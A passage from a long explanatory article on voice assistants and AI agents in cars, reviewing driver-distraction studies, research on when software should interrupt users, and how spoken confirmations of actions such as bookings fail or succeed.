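| Operation span | 52% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s | 19.1 s |

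The totals reflect how long each task lasted, from 35 seconds for a single question to five or six minutes for navigation and operation span. In the longer conversations, which averaged just over two minutes, drivers did not miss more signals as time went on, though the researchers could follow this only up to 14 turns or six minutes. Most participants rated talking to Gemini as easy. Eleven disagreed that it took the same mental effort as a phone call, and six of those said it took more.

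So drivers responded about as well while talking to Gemini as while talking on the phone, and on average they glanced at the screen for well under two seconds. But the load was not small, since miss rates for calls and Gemini were 60 to 67 per cent of the way from the baseline to the operation-span task. A hands-free call was about a third of the way up the Utah scale, but that scale started from driving alone and combined several measures, so the figures are only loosely comparable.

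Drivers also missed a lot of the signals, 29 per cent, when they only had to follow the navigation. The vibration may have been easy to overlook in a moving car, or finding the way without spoken directions may already have been demanding. If the navigation was demanding, the comparison understates how much a conversation adds to the demands of ordinary driving.

The single question is the most relevant task here because it most resembles giving an agent an instruction. It produced the longest glances away from the road and the shortest looks at it, probably in part because drivers had to tap the screen twice to start Gemini Live. Monk and colleagues write that both kinds of Gemini exchange were less demanding than the operation-span task, but the difference in misses was not statistically significant for the single question.

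The lack of a significant difference between Gemini and a phone call also does not prove that the two are equal. Calculated from the published test statistics, the plausible range for the miss rate with a single question runs from about 4 percentage points below that of a call to 7 points above it. A call added 14 points to the baseline. The results therefore rule out a load very much larger than that of a call, but not one about 1.5 times as large. The researchers acknowledge that the detection task is better at separating easy from hard than at separating two moderate loads.

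The analysis may have made every task look less distracting than it was. When a driver missed a turn, met unusually difficult traffic or lost the connection, the researchers replaced the trial with a practice run. Drivers whose minds are on a conversation can be expected to miss turns, so discarding those trials removes some of the evidence of distraction, much as Young's exclusion of driver errors did in the crash data.

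Google paid for the study, helped to conceive it, supplied the software and took part in the decision to publish. Two of the five authors work for Google and the other three for Exponent, a consulting firm. Exponent's account of the project presents the glance times as acceptable under federal guidelines, which is true of the average glance. Only the single question also met NHTSA's 12-second criterion, while calls and longer Gemini conversations met only the car industry's 20-second one. Google's involvement, which the paper discloses, is a reason to want other researchers to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

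### From "like a phone call" to "safe"

Monk and colleagues conclude that their findings support the safe deployment of such assistants in cars. They reason that Gemini demands about as much attention as a hands-free call and that hands-free calls do not raise crash risk. The crash records behind the claim about crash risk are in dispute and cover mostly mild events in front of the car.

Even if calls are harmless, that suggests Gemini is harmless too only if it shares whatever makes calls safe, and slow responses to a vibration don't make a call safe. Victor and colleagues thought that drivers on the phone did well because they kept their eyes on the traffic. Drivers who asked Gemini a single question took significantly longer glances at the screen than drivers making a call, and looked at the road for less than half as long between glances. A wake word that replaced the two taps might remove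 much of this difference.

Drivers can also choose when to make a call. In the road test, the experimenter decided when each task began, so the researchers reasonably note that real use might be easier. But drivers lose that choice when an agent comes back with questions.

The bigger gap for delegated action is that nobody checked whether the drivers had understood or remembered what Gemini told them. Forgetting half of an answer about local history hardly matters, but a driver who forgets half of a hotel's cancellation terms and then says "yes" has approved a booking without knowing all its terms. The test gives a fair estimate of *c*, the attention that a short spoken exchange takes up at moderate speeds, but no estimate of *q*, the chance that the driver catches a mistake.

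### Steadier steering and sleepy drivers

Bond and colleagues at Virginia Tech found that drivers steered more steadily with a voice agent than without one. Forty people, with an average age of 24, drove three routes of about 15 minutes each in a moving-base simulator. On one route they had no agent. On another, a voice offered scripted sympathy after each of four hazards, such as a child running into the road or a car cutting in. On the remaining route, they heard the same sympathy and could also talk freely with CARA, an agent based on ChatGPT, by saying "Hey, CARA".

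Drivers kept a steadier position in the lane with CARA (standard deviation 0.21, against 0.25 in both other conditions) and accelerated and braked more evenly. Of the 39 people whose first choice the researchers could record, 25 liked CARA best.

Steadier driving is not necessarily safer, though, because earlier experiments found that distracted drivers can keep to the lane better than attentive ones. The researchers did not measure mental load. The routes had no turns, and talking was voluntary, so participants could save it for quiet stretches. The results suggest that a conversation the driver controls need not make steering erratic, but they don't show how quickly these drivers would have noticed a pedestrian.

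The recordings also give some idea of what people ask for. Leaving aside replies to the sympathetic remarks, the researchers counted 251 requests and comments. Only ten were requests for the agent to do something, all concerning music or the car itself. Another 78 were random questions, including one about linear programming. Some drivers asked for driving advice, such as whether they could overtake the vehicle ahead. An assistant that cannot see the road should not answer such questions.

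The mental effort of talking may itself help a driver who is falling asleep. The European Transport Safety Council's *New study shows in-car voice assistants could help prevent drowsy driving crashes* (2025) summarises an experiment by British and Chinese researchers with simulated late-night drives. While driving, participants did nothing else, listened passively, listened for meaning, repeated phrases or answered questions. Repeating and answering worked best, and drivers doing either felt less sleepy, held their lane better and paid more attention to the road.

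A 2014 study by Atchley and colleagues, which Bond and colleagues describe, is consistent with this. On a drive of 80 to 90 minutes, people given a verbal task only in the last part kept to their lane better, even though they felt less engaged than at the start.

These results are a reason for an assistant to chat with a tired driver until the next place to stop, but not to ask that driver to make decisions. Someone who needs a quiz to stay awake is in a poor state to judge whether a cancellation is really free, and questions with no money at stake would keep them awake just as well.

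### Voice against touch, and voice with a display

Older comparisons of voice and touch mostly favoured voice, with reservations. The British transport consultancy TRL found in 2020 that voice control slowed drivers' reactions less than touchscreens did. According to Marinissen and Bazilinskyy (2026), in *Visual Feedback for In-Car Voice Assistants*, voice control still slowed reactions more than alcohol or drugs. That comparison makes voice control sound more dangerous than it is, because a voice command lasts seconds while alcohol affects a driver's judgement for the whole journey. The assistants TRL tested in 2020 also understood far less than those of 2026.

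In 2023 Monk and colleagues compared manual and voice versions of a phone's driving mode. The voice version required the least looking but did not consistently reduce mental load. Multiple resource theory predicts this pattern, since moving a task from screen to speech reduces how much the user has to look but not how much they have to think. The pattern should therefore hold for newer assistants, unless they also make the task simpler.

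Combining speech with a screen could make up for some of what speech lacks. The voice would get the driver's attention, and a few words on the screen would remain after the voice stopped. Marinissen and Bazilinskyy tested an even simpler addition, a change of colour. Twenty-four people watched driving scenes from a video game, answered written questions about them and gave voice commands to a mock-up of a car's display. The display showed either no visual feedback, a small conventional animation, or colour that filled the background.

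Eighteen of the 24 participants preferred the background colour. Participants generally noticed the orange flashes that signalled an error, but several missed the colour that signalled success, and some knew only that something had changed. Colour at the edge of vision can apparently prompt a driver to repeat a command, but it is less reliable for confirming that the assistant carried it out. In the accompanying online survey, 82 of 151 people wanted both sound and visual feedback, and 49 wanted sound alone.

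Nobody in this experiment was driving, so liking a display doesn't show that a person would drive well with it. Drivers in the Utah road tests glanced at the display even when a voice task didn't require it. The screen should therefore show few enough words to read in one glance, and the driver should be able to manage without them.

### Rules for voice in cars

NHTSA planned its voice guidelines as the last of three stages and has not issued them. The first stage covered built-in screens and controls. People who commented on its draft asked NHTSA to address voice and mental distraction as soon as possible, and the final document includes a section on their requests. NHTSA (2016) then proposed second-stage guidelines for phones and other portable devices.

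In 2026 NHTSA was still preparing to gather evidence. Its February notice, *Distraction* (2026), invited comments on a planned study of modern voice commands. A later notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Distraction*, announced that the agency would seek the required approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget.

*CR Comments on Modern Voice Commands Research* (2026), by the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, describes a planned study in which drivers will do three common tasks by voice and by touchscreen, and a fourth by voice alone. Researchers will record their eye movements, pupil size, heart rate and responses to a detection task. Consumer Reports supports the study but objects that the plan does not mention a comparison with driving without any of these tasks. Without that comparison, the results could show that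 voice is better than touch but not how much either adds to the demands of ordinary driving.

The organisation also wants the study to capture failed commands. The plan has drivers use a system they already know, but NHTSA's earlier research found that recognition errors were frequent and that error-free trials did not represent normal use. The same objection applies to the Gemini test, because researchers replaced trials that had technical problems.

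Apple's rules for CarPlay are more specific than anything the US government has issued on voice. 9to5Mac reported in February 2026 that Apple requires conversational apps to start in voice mode and tells developers not to show text or images in reply to a question. iDrop News' *iOS 26.4 Opens CarPlay to ChatGPT and Gemini* adds that an app may keep its audio connection open only while someone is using its voice features. Developers must build their displays from Apple's templates, and AppleInsider's *AI agents are coming to CarPlay but they're not getting the keys* reports that voice apps can stack these only three levels deep.

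Every type of CarPlay app can now use the voice screen, according to Apple's *Rev up your CarPlay app* (2026), a talk for developers about iOS 27. The screen can show a short prompt, an animated icon and up to two action buttons, for example to start navigation or place a call. It can also appear on top of a map, where Apple recommends shorter text. Apple suggests playing sounds while the app is still working on a reply, so that users don't have to guess what a silence means.

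An Apple staff member adds, in the developer forum discussion *Entitlement review and monetization*, that apps must not require drivers to handle their iPhone. If an action is blocked, for instance because it needs a paid subscription, the app must not tell the driver to pick up the phone to unblock it. An agent in CarPlay could therefore say that the hotel booking can be cancelled for free until six and offer two buttons, but it could not display the full terms or tell the driver to read them on the phone.

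### Which content suits which channel

The choice between speech and a screen depends mainly on what the user has to do with a message, and less on how important it is. A long contract is unsuitable for speech even though it is important, but a trivial message like "Dana has your message" takes only two seconds to say. The table applies this to the driver who asked for three things in one sentence. It is based on multiple resource theory and on how long messages take to say, and designers would still need to test it on the road.

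| What the agent has to convey | Channel while driving | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The message to Dana has gone | A sound or a few spoken words | Nothing to compare or decide |
| The meeting is now on Thursday at 4:30 | Speech, with the day and time on screen | Numbers are easy to mishear, and one glance can check them |
| The hotel is free to cancel until six | Speech, with the deadline near the start | The decision may not wait until the driver parks |
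| The full cancellation terms, or four other hotels | Screen, after parking | The driver needs to compare and reread |
| A client's name or a price, with someone else in the car | Screen, after parking | The passenger would hear it |

The hotel is the awkward case because the decision depends on terms that may run to 100 words, and the driver can't read them before the deadline. Hearing a summary takes five seconds instead of the 40 needed for the full terms, but the driver then relies on the agent to have picked the right clause. If the terms are too complicated to summarise honestly in a sentence, the agent would do better to say so and suggest a stop before six than to read them all out.

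A walker can stop and read, so the agent can use the screen for anything that justifies standing still. Speech through headphones may also mask the sound of traffic. Showing the long version on a screen after parking does not work for a blind user, who needs it as speech or braille that they can pause, repeat and search by heading. These controls would also help a sighted driver who missed the word "non-refundable".

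## When an assistant should interrupt

An agent that needs a spoken answer by six o'clock can still choose when to ask. McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, counted interruptions among the drawbacks of delegating tasks to software agents. Users have to supervise their agents, and an agent sometimes has to interrupt what its user is doing.

An interruption has four parts. The alert is the tone or voice that draws the user's attention. The switch is the move away from the primary task. A cook can put the knife down, but a driver has to keep driving and can only give the road less attention. Handling covers hearing the question, thinking about it and answering. The return is the move back to the primary task, which includes finding out what has changed in the meantime.

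Shortening the question reduces the time the user spends dealing with it, but not the distraction of the alert or the slower reactions afterwards. An alert can distract people even if they never respond to it, as it did the students who left their phones buzzing. The Utah drivers still reacted slowly up to 27 seconds after a voice command.

An interrupted person can also fail to return to the original task. McFarlane describes an airline crew in Detroit who were working through their pre-flight checklist when an air traffic controller called with new taxiing instructions and a warning about wind shear. The pilots dealt with the call but never went back to the checklist. They took off with the wing flaps in the wrong position and crashed. Similarly, a driver who answers a question about a hotel while looking for an exit could forget to resume looking and miss the exit.

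### Four ways to choose the moment

McFarlane distinguished four ways to decide when to interrupt someone. With immediate interruption, an agent that has a question for a driver asks it at once, whatever the driver is doing. With negotiated interruption, the agent plays a tone and the driver decides when to hear the question. With mediated interruption, a separate program holds the question until it estimates that the driver is free. With scheduled interruption, the agent saves its questions for fixed times, such as every 15 minutes.

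*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) gives the full results of an experiment with all four methods. Thirty-six people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times to reach safety. Every few seconds a small puzzle covered the game, and the player had to match coloured shapes before going back. The game kept running unseen behind the puzzle. A round lasted four and a half minutes and contained 59 jumpers and 80 puzzles.

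The immediate version showed each puzzle as soon as it was due. The negotiated version signalled each puzzle with a brief flash, and the player pressed a key when ready. The mediated version held puzzles back until few jumpers were on the screen, and the scheduled version showed them every 25 seconds.

| Method | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Players dealt with puzzles soonest | Most wrong answers to puzzles, and most switching back and forth |
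| Negotiated | Players saved the most jumpers | Players put puzzles off and left more of them undone |
| Mediated | Players left few puzzles undone | Players saved fewer jumpers than with negotiation |
| Scheduled | Least switching back and forth | Players saved the fewest jumpers |

For example, one player saved 80 of 118 jumpers over two rounds without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 each with immediate and mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

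McFarlane concluded that negotiation is the best general choice, but that immediate interruption is better when small differences in how promptly people respond are critical. This exception matters for delegated actions with deadlines. A driver can keep putting off a question about dinner without losing anything, but will lose the free cancellation by putting off the hotel question past the six o'clock deadline.

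Seventeen players ranked negotiation first, but five ranked it last. Players also tended to perform best with the method they liked best, which is a reason to let users choose. However, they ranked the methods after playing, so some may have preferred a method because they had done well with it.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much switching disrupts a driver who hears a question, because a voice doesn't hide the road as the puzzles hid the game. But matching two shapes takes a moment and requires no memory of earlier events, so the puzzles were much easier to handle than a decision about a hotel. Negotiating also takes time. Asking for permission to say "Dana has your message" would take longer than saying it.

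### Weighing an interruption against a delay

Even with negotiation, the agent has to decide when to play the tone. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, a paper they first presented in 1999, worked out a rule for software that makes this decision by itself. The software can't be certain what the user is doing, so it gives each possible state of attention a probability and averages the costs:

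expected cost of asking now = Σ *p*(state) × *C*(state)

*C*(state) is the cost of interrupting a user in that state. Suppose this cost is 5 units during a merge and 1 on a quiet road. If the agent estimates a 30 per cent chance that the driver is merging and a 70 per cent chance of a quiet road, the expected cost of asking now is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 units.

The researchers handled urgency in a similar way. Their software estimated how likely an email was to belong to each of several classes of urgency, and each class had its own loss per minute of delay. An alert is worthwhile when

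minutes saved × expected loss per minute > expected cost of asking now

An alert saves the time between its arrival and when the user would have seen the message anyway. Office workers who check their mail every few minutes therefore gain little from one. A driver may not look at the phone until the end of the journey, so an alert can save far more time, though it also comes at a worse moment.

Now suppose the agent knows the driver is merging and expects the road to be quiet in three minutes. Each minute of delay causes a loss of 0.1 units.

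| Choice | Interruption | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask during the merge | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ask in three minutes | 1 | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1.3 |

Waiting is clearly better. With the quiet road three minutes away, asking during the merge would be better only if each minute of delay counted for more than (5 − 1) ÷ 3 = 1.33 units, about 13 times the assumed figure. At the assumed 0.1 units a minute, the quiet road would have to be more than 40 minutes away.

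The weak point of such a calculation is its inputs. Horvitz's group at Microsoft Research estimated the cost of an interruption by asking people how much they would pay to avoid it in different situations. This works reasonably well in an office, where the person answering is also the one harmed by the interruption. A driver's answer would leave out the risk to other people on the road, and perhaps also the greater chance of carelessly saying "yes" to the assistant while merging.

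A constant loss per minute also describes the hotel question poorly. Waiting from 5:30 to 5:40 costs the driver almost nothing, but waiting from 5:55 to 6:05 may cost a night's room charge.

### Waiting for a break, up to a limit

Bounded deferral is a simple way to deal with deadlines. If a message arrives while the user is busy, the software delivers it when the user becomes free or after a set maximum time, whichever comes first.

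In an office, the wait for a busy user to become free is usually short. In *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*, Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied 113 Microsoft employees. The employees had written rules defining when they were busy, based on the program they were using and whether someone was talking nearby. Over three working days, the researchers recorded 4,803 busy spells, which lasted 43 seconds on average (standard deviation 52 seconds). Most ended within one or two minutes.

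The researchers expected messages to wait for less than the full length of a spell, since a message can arrive partway through. This is true of any single spell, but long spells catch more messages than short ones. If messages arrive at random, the average wait is

(mean² + standard deviation²) ÷ (2 × mean) = (43² + 52²) ÷ (2 × 43) ≈ 53 seconds

A message that arrives during a busy spell therefore waits, on average, slightly longer than the average spell lasts. This delay still matters little for most email.

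For two employees, the researchers also compared a week of incoming email with the times when each person was busy. Alerts for every message would have interrupted one of them 20 times during busy periods and the other 80 times. Delaying alerts by up to four minutes would have reduced these counts to 4 and 0. Because the researchers calculated these results from records, they don't show whether either person would have worked better with delayed alerts.

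Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how long the maximum delay should be. In the simplest version of their model, a busy user becomes free at a constant rate *λ*, so that the average wait is 1/*λ* minutes. Waiting one more moment is worthwhile as long as

loss per minute of delay < *λ* × *c*

where *c* is the cost that the software avoids by waiting until the user is free. They assumed that interrupting a free user costs nothing. In the example with the merge it costs 1 unit, so the saving is 5 − 1 = 4. With an average wait of three minutes, *λ* is 1/3 and the limit is 4/3, the same 1.33 units a minute as before.

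A maximum delay is useful only when the loss from waiting starts small and later rises sharply, as it does with a cancellation deadline. If the loss per minute stays constant, the agent should ask at once when that loss is above the limit and otherwise wait for as long as it takes.

Suppose it is 5:40, the driver is busy, and the agent needs the answer by 5:55 to have time to cancel the room. If demanding stretches of road last three minutes on average, the model gives a less than 1 per cent chance that the driver will still be busy at 5:55. If they last 20 minutes on average, as they might in a crowded city, the chance is 47 per cent. An agent that waited for a quiet road would then have to interrupt a busy driver almost half the time, so it would do better to choose the least demanding moment in those 15 minutes.

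Office software can deliver a message as soon as the time is up, but a driver may be in the middle of a merge at that moment. An agent in a car should therefore set its limit a minute or two early so that it can wait for the merge to finish. It also needs a safe default, such as keeping the room, in case the driver doesn't answer.

### Breaks in a task and breaks in the traffic

Waiting to interrupt helps only if it leads to a better moment. Experiments with people at computers suggest that good moments come between steps of a task, for example after finishing one paragraph and before starting the next. At that point, people have little half-finished work to remember.

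*When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) reviews research on the timing of interruptions. Adamczyk and Bailey (2004) found that how disruptive an interruption is depends on when in the task it comes. Bailey and Konstan (2006) found that interrupting people in the middle of an activity, rather than at a boundary between activities, made them slower, more annoyed and more anxious, and led to more errors. Researchers in early experiments chose the moments by hand, so it was unclear whether software could find them. Iqbal and Bailey later developed a system that links notifications to the structure of the user's task, and their work also supports delivering notifications at boundaries. McFarlane likewise found that players did better at both the game and the puzzles when interruptions came during lulls.

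*Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (Zepf, Stampf and colleagues, 2026) summarises an on-road experiment by Semmens and colleagues about when to approach a driver. Approaching drivers could cause stress just before or during a manoeuvre such as a turn, or when they were unsure of the way. Semmens and colleagues also showed that readily available data from the car can help to choose better moments. Wu and colleagues combined such data with physiological and visual measurements to predict when drivers were available.

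An agent could already do part of this with the navigation route. If a turn is 400 metres away, the agent can hold its question until the driver has made the turn and is settled on the new road. A red light is a worse time to ask, because the driver may still be distracted by the question when the light changes.

Traffic seems to matter less when the car does the driving. In a simulator study by Mathis and colleagues, which Zepf and colleagues also describe, most traffic situations did not affect whether people found it appropriate for an automated car to start an interaction with them. The exceptions were extreme situations, such as an approaching emergency vehicle.

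### Speaking, waiting or saying nothing

In September 2026, Hamid and colleagues reported an experiment on an assistant that can also omit information. Forty-one people took simulated rides in a driverless car, wearing a virtual-reality headset that let them see their own phones. They watched the road, watched a video on their phones, or did a counting task on their phones that had regular pauses.

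Each passenger experienced two policies. Under the event-triggered policy, the car announced every event immediately. Under the context-sensitive policy, it spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or said nothing, depending on the event and the passenger's activity. Passengers gave ratings from 1 to 7 after each event. The table shows changes from the event-triggered policy to the context-sensitive one.

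| Event | Passenger's activity | Context-sensitive policy | Felt interruption | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | Watching the road | Silent | 3.68 → 1.49 | 4.71 → 2.39 |
| Roadworks | Watching the road | Silent | 3.90 → 1.63 | 3.85 → 2.51 |
| Emergency vehicle | Phone task with pauses | Spoke at once | 1.90 → 2.46 | 5.88 → 5.93 |
| Later arrival time | Phone task with pauses | Waited 20 seconds | 4.02 → 2.56 | 3.98 → 4.22 |
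| Blocked drop-off point | Video on phone | Waited 20 seconds | 4.34 → 2.51 | 5.10 → 4.78 |
| Slight slowdown | Video on phone | Silent | 4.39 → 2.20 | 3.56 → 2.44 |
| All six | | | 3.71 → 2.14 | 4.51 → 3.71 |

Passengers also rated the context-sensitive policy as more appropriate overall (5.09 against 4.50). Their trust in the car's decisions about when to speak was almost the same under both policies (4.96 and 4.95), but with 41 people, the experiment could have missed a difference of up to about half a point in either direction.

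The large drop in felt interruption is partly a result of the comparison itself, because a silent car can hardly interrupt. The two delayed messages are more informative, because passengers heard the same words but felt less interrupted, and found the messages about as useful as without the delay. Silence also reduced interruption, but passengers missed the information.

Both policies gave the same emergency vehicle message at the same moment, yet passengers rated it 0.56 points more interrupting under the context-sensitive policy, perhaps because a voice stands out more in a quieter ride. Ratings can therefore differ by about half a point for reasons other than a message's timing. The drops for the delayed messages, 1.46 and 1.83 points, are well above that.

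Some passengers thought silence might mean the car had missed the event. Those who already trusted automated vehicles liked the context-sensitive policy more, while those who trusted them less wanted to hear from the car more often. One participant was "comfortable with delay, but not with losing the update completely". The researchers suggest that the car give a brief acknowledgement at once and the details later if the passenger still needs them.

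This advice is harder to apply to delegated action. Silence leaves a driver with less information than it left these passengers, because an agent moving a meeting isn't visible in the way that a car stopping for a pedestrian is. But if the agent says "I have a question about the hotel for later", the driver may spend the next few minutes wondering what the question is.

The participants were passengers aged 19 to 30, who could safely give a message their full attention. None of the messages required a decision. The researchers had set the policy by hand before the experiment, and they knew what each passenger was doing because they had assigned the activities. The results show that people like well-timed messages, but not that software could choose the timing during an ordinary ride or that a driver would be safer.

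### Wrong guesses, sensors and queues

Outside the laboratory, software has to work out for itself how busy the user is. Horvitz and Apacible (2003), in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, trained models to estimate from recorded data how disruptive an interruption would be. Office workers watched videos of their own work and marked when an interruption would have been very disruptive or only slightly so. Drivers could do the same with recordings of their journeys, but they may not remember how hard they were concentrating, and the video would not show that they were worried about a sick child.

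Asking drivers whether they are free is not a reliable way to find out. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a partly automated car that asks its driver to look up from a film because of roadworks ahead. The driver glances at the road and says, "I'm ready." The glance may show that the driver has understood the situation, or only that they are complying with the request. The words may express trust in the car or a wish to cooperate rather than readiness to drive. The question also takes up the driver's attention and so changes the state it is meant to measure.

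The example with the merge shows how much accuracy the agent needs. If it waits three minutes when the road is already quiet, it wastes 0.3 units. If it asks when the driver is merging, it wastes 5 − 1.3 = 3.7 units. It should therefore wait whenever the chance of a merge is above

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 3.7) = 7.5 per cent

A crude detector that often mistakes quiet roads for busy ones is good enough here, as long as it rarely mistakes busy roads for quiet ones. More urgent matters require fewer false alarms. If each minute of delay did 1 unit of harm, the agent should wait only when the chance of a merge was above 75 per cent, and frequent false alarms would do real harm by causing needless delays.

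Urgency is also easy to misjudge. In the email study by Horvitz and colleagues, the software misclassified a small share of messages. A hotel's deadline is clearer, but an agent can misread that too. If the deadline is six o'clock in the hotel's time zone, an hour ahead of the driver's, an agent that waits until 5:55 on the driver's clock is 55 minutes late. An agent should check the deadline more carefully before deferring a question than before asking it right away.

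Better guesses about when to interrupt usually require more sensors, which reduces privacy. The 1999 design by Horvitz and colleagues used the user's calendar, office sounds, the program in use, and mouse and keyboard activity. A car could add a heart rate sensor and a camera pointed at the driver's face. Its microphones would also pick up passengers, who never agreed to let an assistant listen for pauses in their conversation. Speed, steering, indicators and the distance to the next turn reveal less about the people in the car, and the work of Semmens and colleagues suggests that such data already helps. Designers should find out how well these signals work before they add a camera. Even these signals can reveal where someone has been, but the car can decide whether to speak without keeping a lasting record of them.

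Deferring questions creates another problem when several are waiting. If the agent saves up four and asks them all on the first quiet stretch, the driver may still be answering at the next junction. McFarlane's mediated version limited the backlog by interrupting sooner as puzzles accumulated. When the game was moderately busy, it let only a few wait, and even at the busiest times it held back no more than six. A car should not copy this directly, because interrupting a driver during a merge is no safer when many questions are waiting.

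Horvitz and colleagues proposed combining several messages into one alert. The value of the messages adds up, while the user has to deal with only one alert, although a longer one. Their formula for *n* messages is

net value = sum of the values of the *n* messages − cost of one alert containing *n* messages

Adding up the value of waiting messages can overstate their total value if they concern the same thing. Three emails about one moved meeting are hardly more useful than the last one alone. Combining messages works better for news than for questions. "Dana has your message and the meeting is on Thursday" is one easy sentence, but a driver who has to choose a meeting time and accept a cancellation fee still has two decisions to make. The agent should ask the question with the nearest deadline, check whether the others still matter, and leave as many as possible until the driver has parked.

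Holding back every message can also make users more distracted. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) asked office workers to turn off their email notifications for a week. Some opened their email less often, but others opened it more often, and participants said they valued knowing what had arrived even though the alerts distracted them. A driver who hears nothing from an agent about a hotel may likewise pick up the phone to check, which is more dangerous than hearing a short message on a quiet road.

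## What to confirm, and how to ask by voice

Once an agent has found a quiet stretch of road, it still has to ask a question that gets an informative answer. "Shall I go ahead?" is quick to say, but the agent learns little from a "yes" if the driver has forgotten which of three jobs the agent was working on.

### Confirmation, clarification, notice and undo

In a confirmation, the agent asks the user to approve a specific action before carrying it out. In a clarification, the agent asks for something it doesn't know. In a notice, the agent tells the user something and doesn't need an answer. Undo lets the user reverse an action afterwards.

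| Kind | Example | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | "Dana Whitlock or Dana Reyes?" | Supply what is missing |
| Confirmation | "Tell Dana Whitlock you'll be 20 minutes late?" | Accept or refuse |
| Notice | "Dana has your message." | Nothing |
| Undo | "Gym moved to Friday. Say 'undo' to put it back." | Nothing, unless it is wrong |

Dong, Hu and colleagues, in *Value of Information*, explain that users leave things out of their requests, so an agent must either act on incomplete information or interrupt to ask for clarification. Confirmation involves a similar trade-off but catches different mistakes. If a driver asks to move a meeting without choosing a time and the agent replies "Move it to Thursday at 4:30?", the driver may agree without realising that Wednesday was also possible. The agent should have asked what the driver wanted instead of asking for approval.

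A confirmation is valid only if the user hears what the agent is about to do, understands the important details and can refuse. A driver who says "yes" only to silence the voice, or who misses the word "non-refundable", has not given valid confirmation. The user can't refuse if the agent has already acted or if it repeats the question until it gets a "yes".

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

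Researchers who built telephone enquiry systems in the 1990s had to decide how a system should check what it had heard. With explicit confirmation, the system asks a separate question to check, such as "Send it?" With implicit confirmation, it says what it has understood as it proceeds with the task, as in "Telling Dana you'll be 20 minutes late...", and continues unless the user objects.

Danieli and Gerbino's *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system* compares two versions of an Italian train-enquiry service. In a sample call to the version that asked for explicit confirmation, the system heard "Trento" when the caller said "Torino". It asked whether the caller wanted to go from Trento to Milan, and then whether Trento was right. It then asked for the city again and had the caller say "yes" to each city. The caller had to speak six times to settle two names.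 In a call to the other version, the system misheard "Milano" as "Merano" and asked what time the caller wanted to leave Merano. The caller corrected the city and gave the time in one reply.

The explicit version did better overall. In the first trial, experts judged 77.6 per cent of its utterances appropriate, against 49.2 per cent for the other version. But the two versions also differed in other ways. The speech recogniser got only about half the words right, and carrying on from a guess works much better when few guesses are wrong.

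In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) studied how people object when a system gets something wrong. They analysed 443 replies to confirmation questions, taken from 120 calls that twenty people made to two Dutch train-timetable systems. The system had something wrong in 145 of those cases.

| Question | Replies | Average words | Contained "yes" or similar | Contained "no" or similar |
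|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, correct | 211 | 1.7 | 92.8% | 0% |
| Explicit, wrong | 116 | 3.4 | 6.1% | 56.6% |
| Implicit, correct | 87 | 3.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Implicit, wrong | 29 | 7.1 | 0% | 15.4% |

Only 56.6 per cent of the replies to an explicit question that contained an error included a "no". Many callers just gave the right station or time. A few said "yes", as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel", because part of the question was correct. An agent that checks only for "no" would miss more than two objections in five. If it treats everything except a "yes" as an objection, it catches 94 per cent of them, and only 12 per cent of the replies it stops for are false alarms. An agent should follow this stricter rule before spending money, and should not count "yes, but" as a "yes".

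Wrong implicit confirmations were harder to correct. Callers needed seven words on average because they had to reject an assumption in the question. That is a drawback in a car, since speaking seems to interfere with driving more than listening does.

Callers in the study said nothing after only six implicit questions, and three of those questions contained an error. The sample is tiny, but nothing in it suggests that an agent should treat silence as agreement.

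The figures in the table leave out callers who accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. They show how people object once they notice an error, but not how many notice, so the study doesn't give the catch rate, *q*.

Krahmer and colleagues recommend starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit questions when something goes wrong. Users in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) preferred a single confirmation at the end when there were no errors, but explicit confirmation when there was an error. Nuance's *Requesting confirmation*, a guide for designers of voice applications, also advises confirming related items together, because unnecessary confirmations can double the length of a conversation.

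All of this suits a timetable enquiry, where a mistake wastes a minute of the caller's time. An agent that takes actions must also wait before acting if it uses implicit confirmation. If it sends the message while it is still saying "Telling Dana...", the driver has been notified but can no longer stop it.

### How a spoken approval goes wrong

In 2018 an Amazon Echo, a speaker with the voice assistant Alexa, sent a recording of a private conversation to one of its owner's contacts. Fortune (2018) printed Amazon's explanation. The speaker activated at a word that sounded like "Alexa" and interpreted the conversation that followed as a request to send a message. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched more background conversation to a name in the contact list. It then asked whether the name was right and detected someone saying "right".

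Amazon called the case very rare, but the smart speaker had asked an explicit question and accepted an answer from people who didn't know they were talking to it. The same could happen in a car, where the radio may be on and a passenger reading out directions may say "right" every few minutes. Before an action with serious consequences, an agent should require an answer that names the action, because such an answer is less likely to be said by chance.

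Correcting an agent by voice is difficult because it often mishears the correction. Krahmer and colleagues cite Levow's 1998 finding that the chance of a recognition error was 16 per cent after a correctly recognised utterance but 44 per cent after a misrecognised one. They suspect that people over-pronounce their words when a machine has misheard them. Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg (2000), in *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems*, also found that their system misrecognised corrections more often than other utterances but was no more likely to reject them, so it would have acted on the misheard correction.

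Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but the problem remains. In one example in *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a user spelled out a name, "D-U-N-Z-O", and the system still produced "Zoe". In another, asking about the doubtful words in a financial statement cut the error rate from 41.0 to 2.4 per cent. Asking about a doubtful word can evidently work very well, but an agent about to send money should not assume that asking has corrected the recipient's name.

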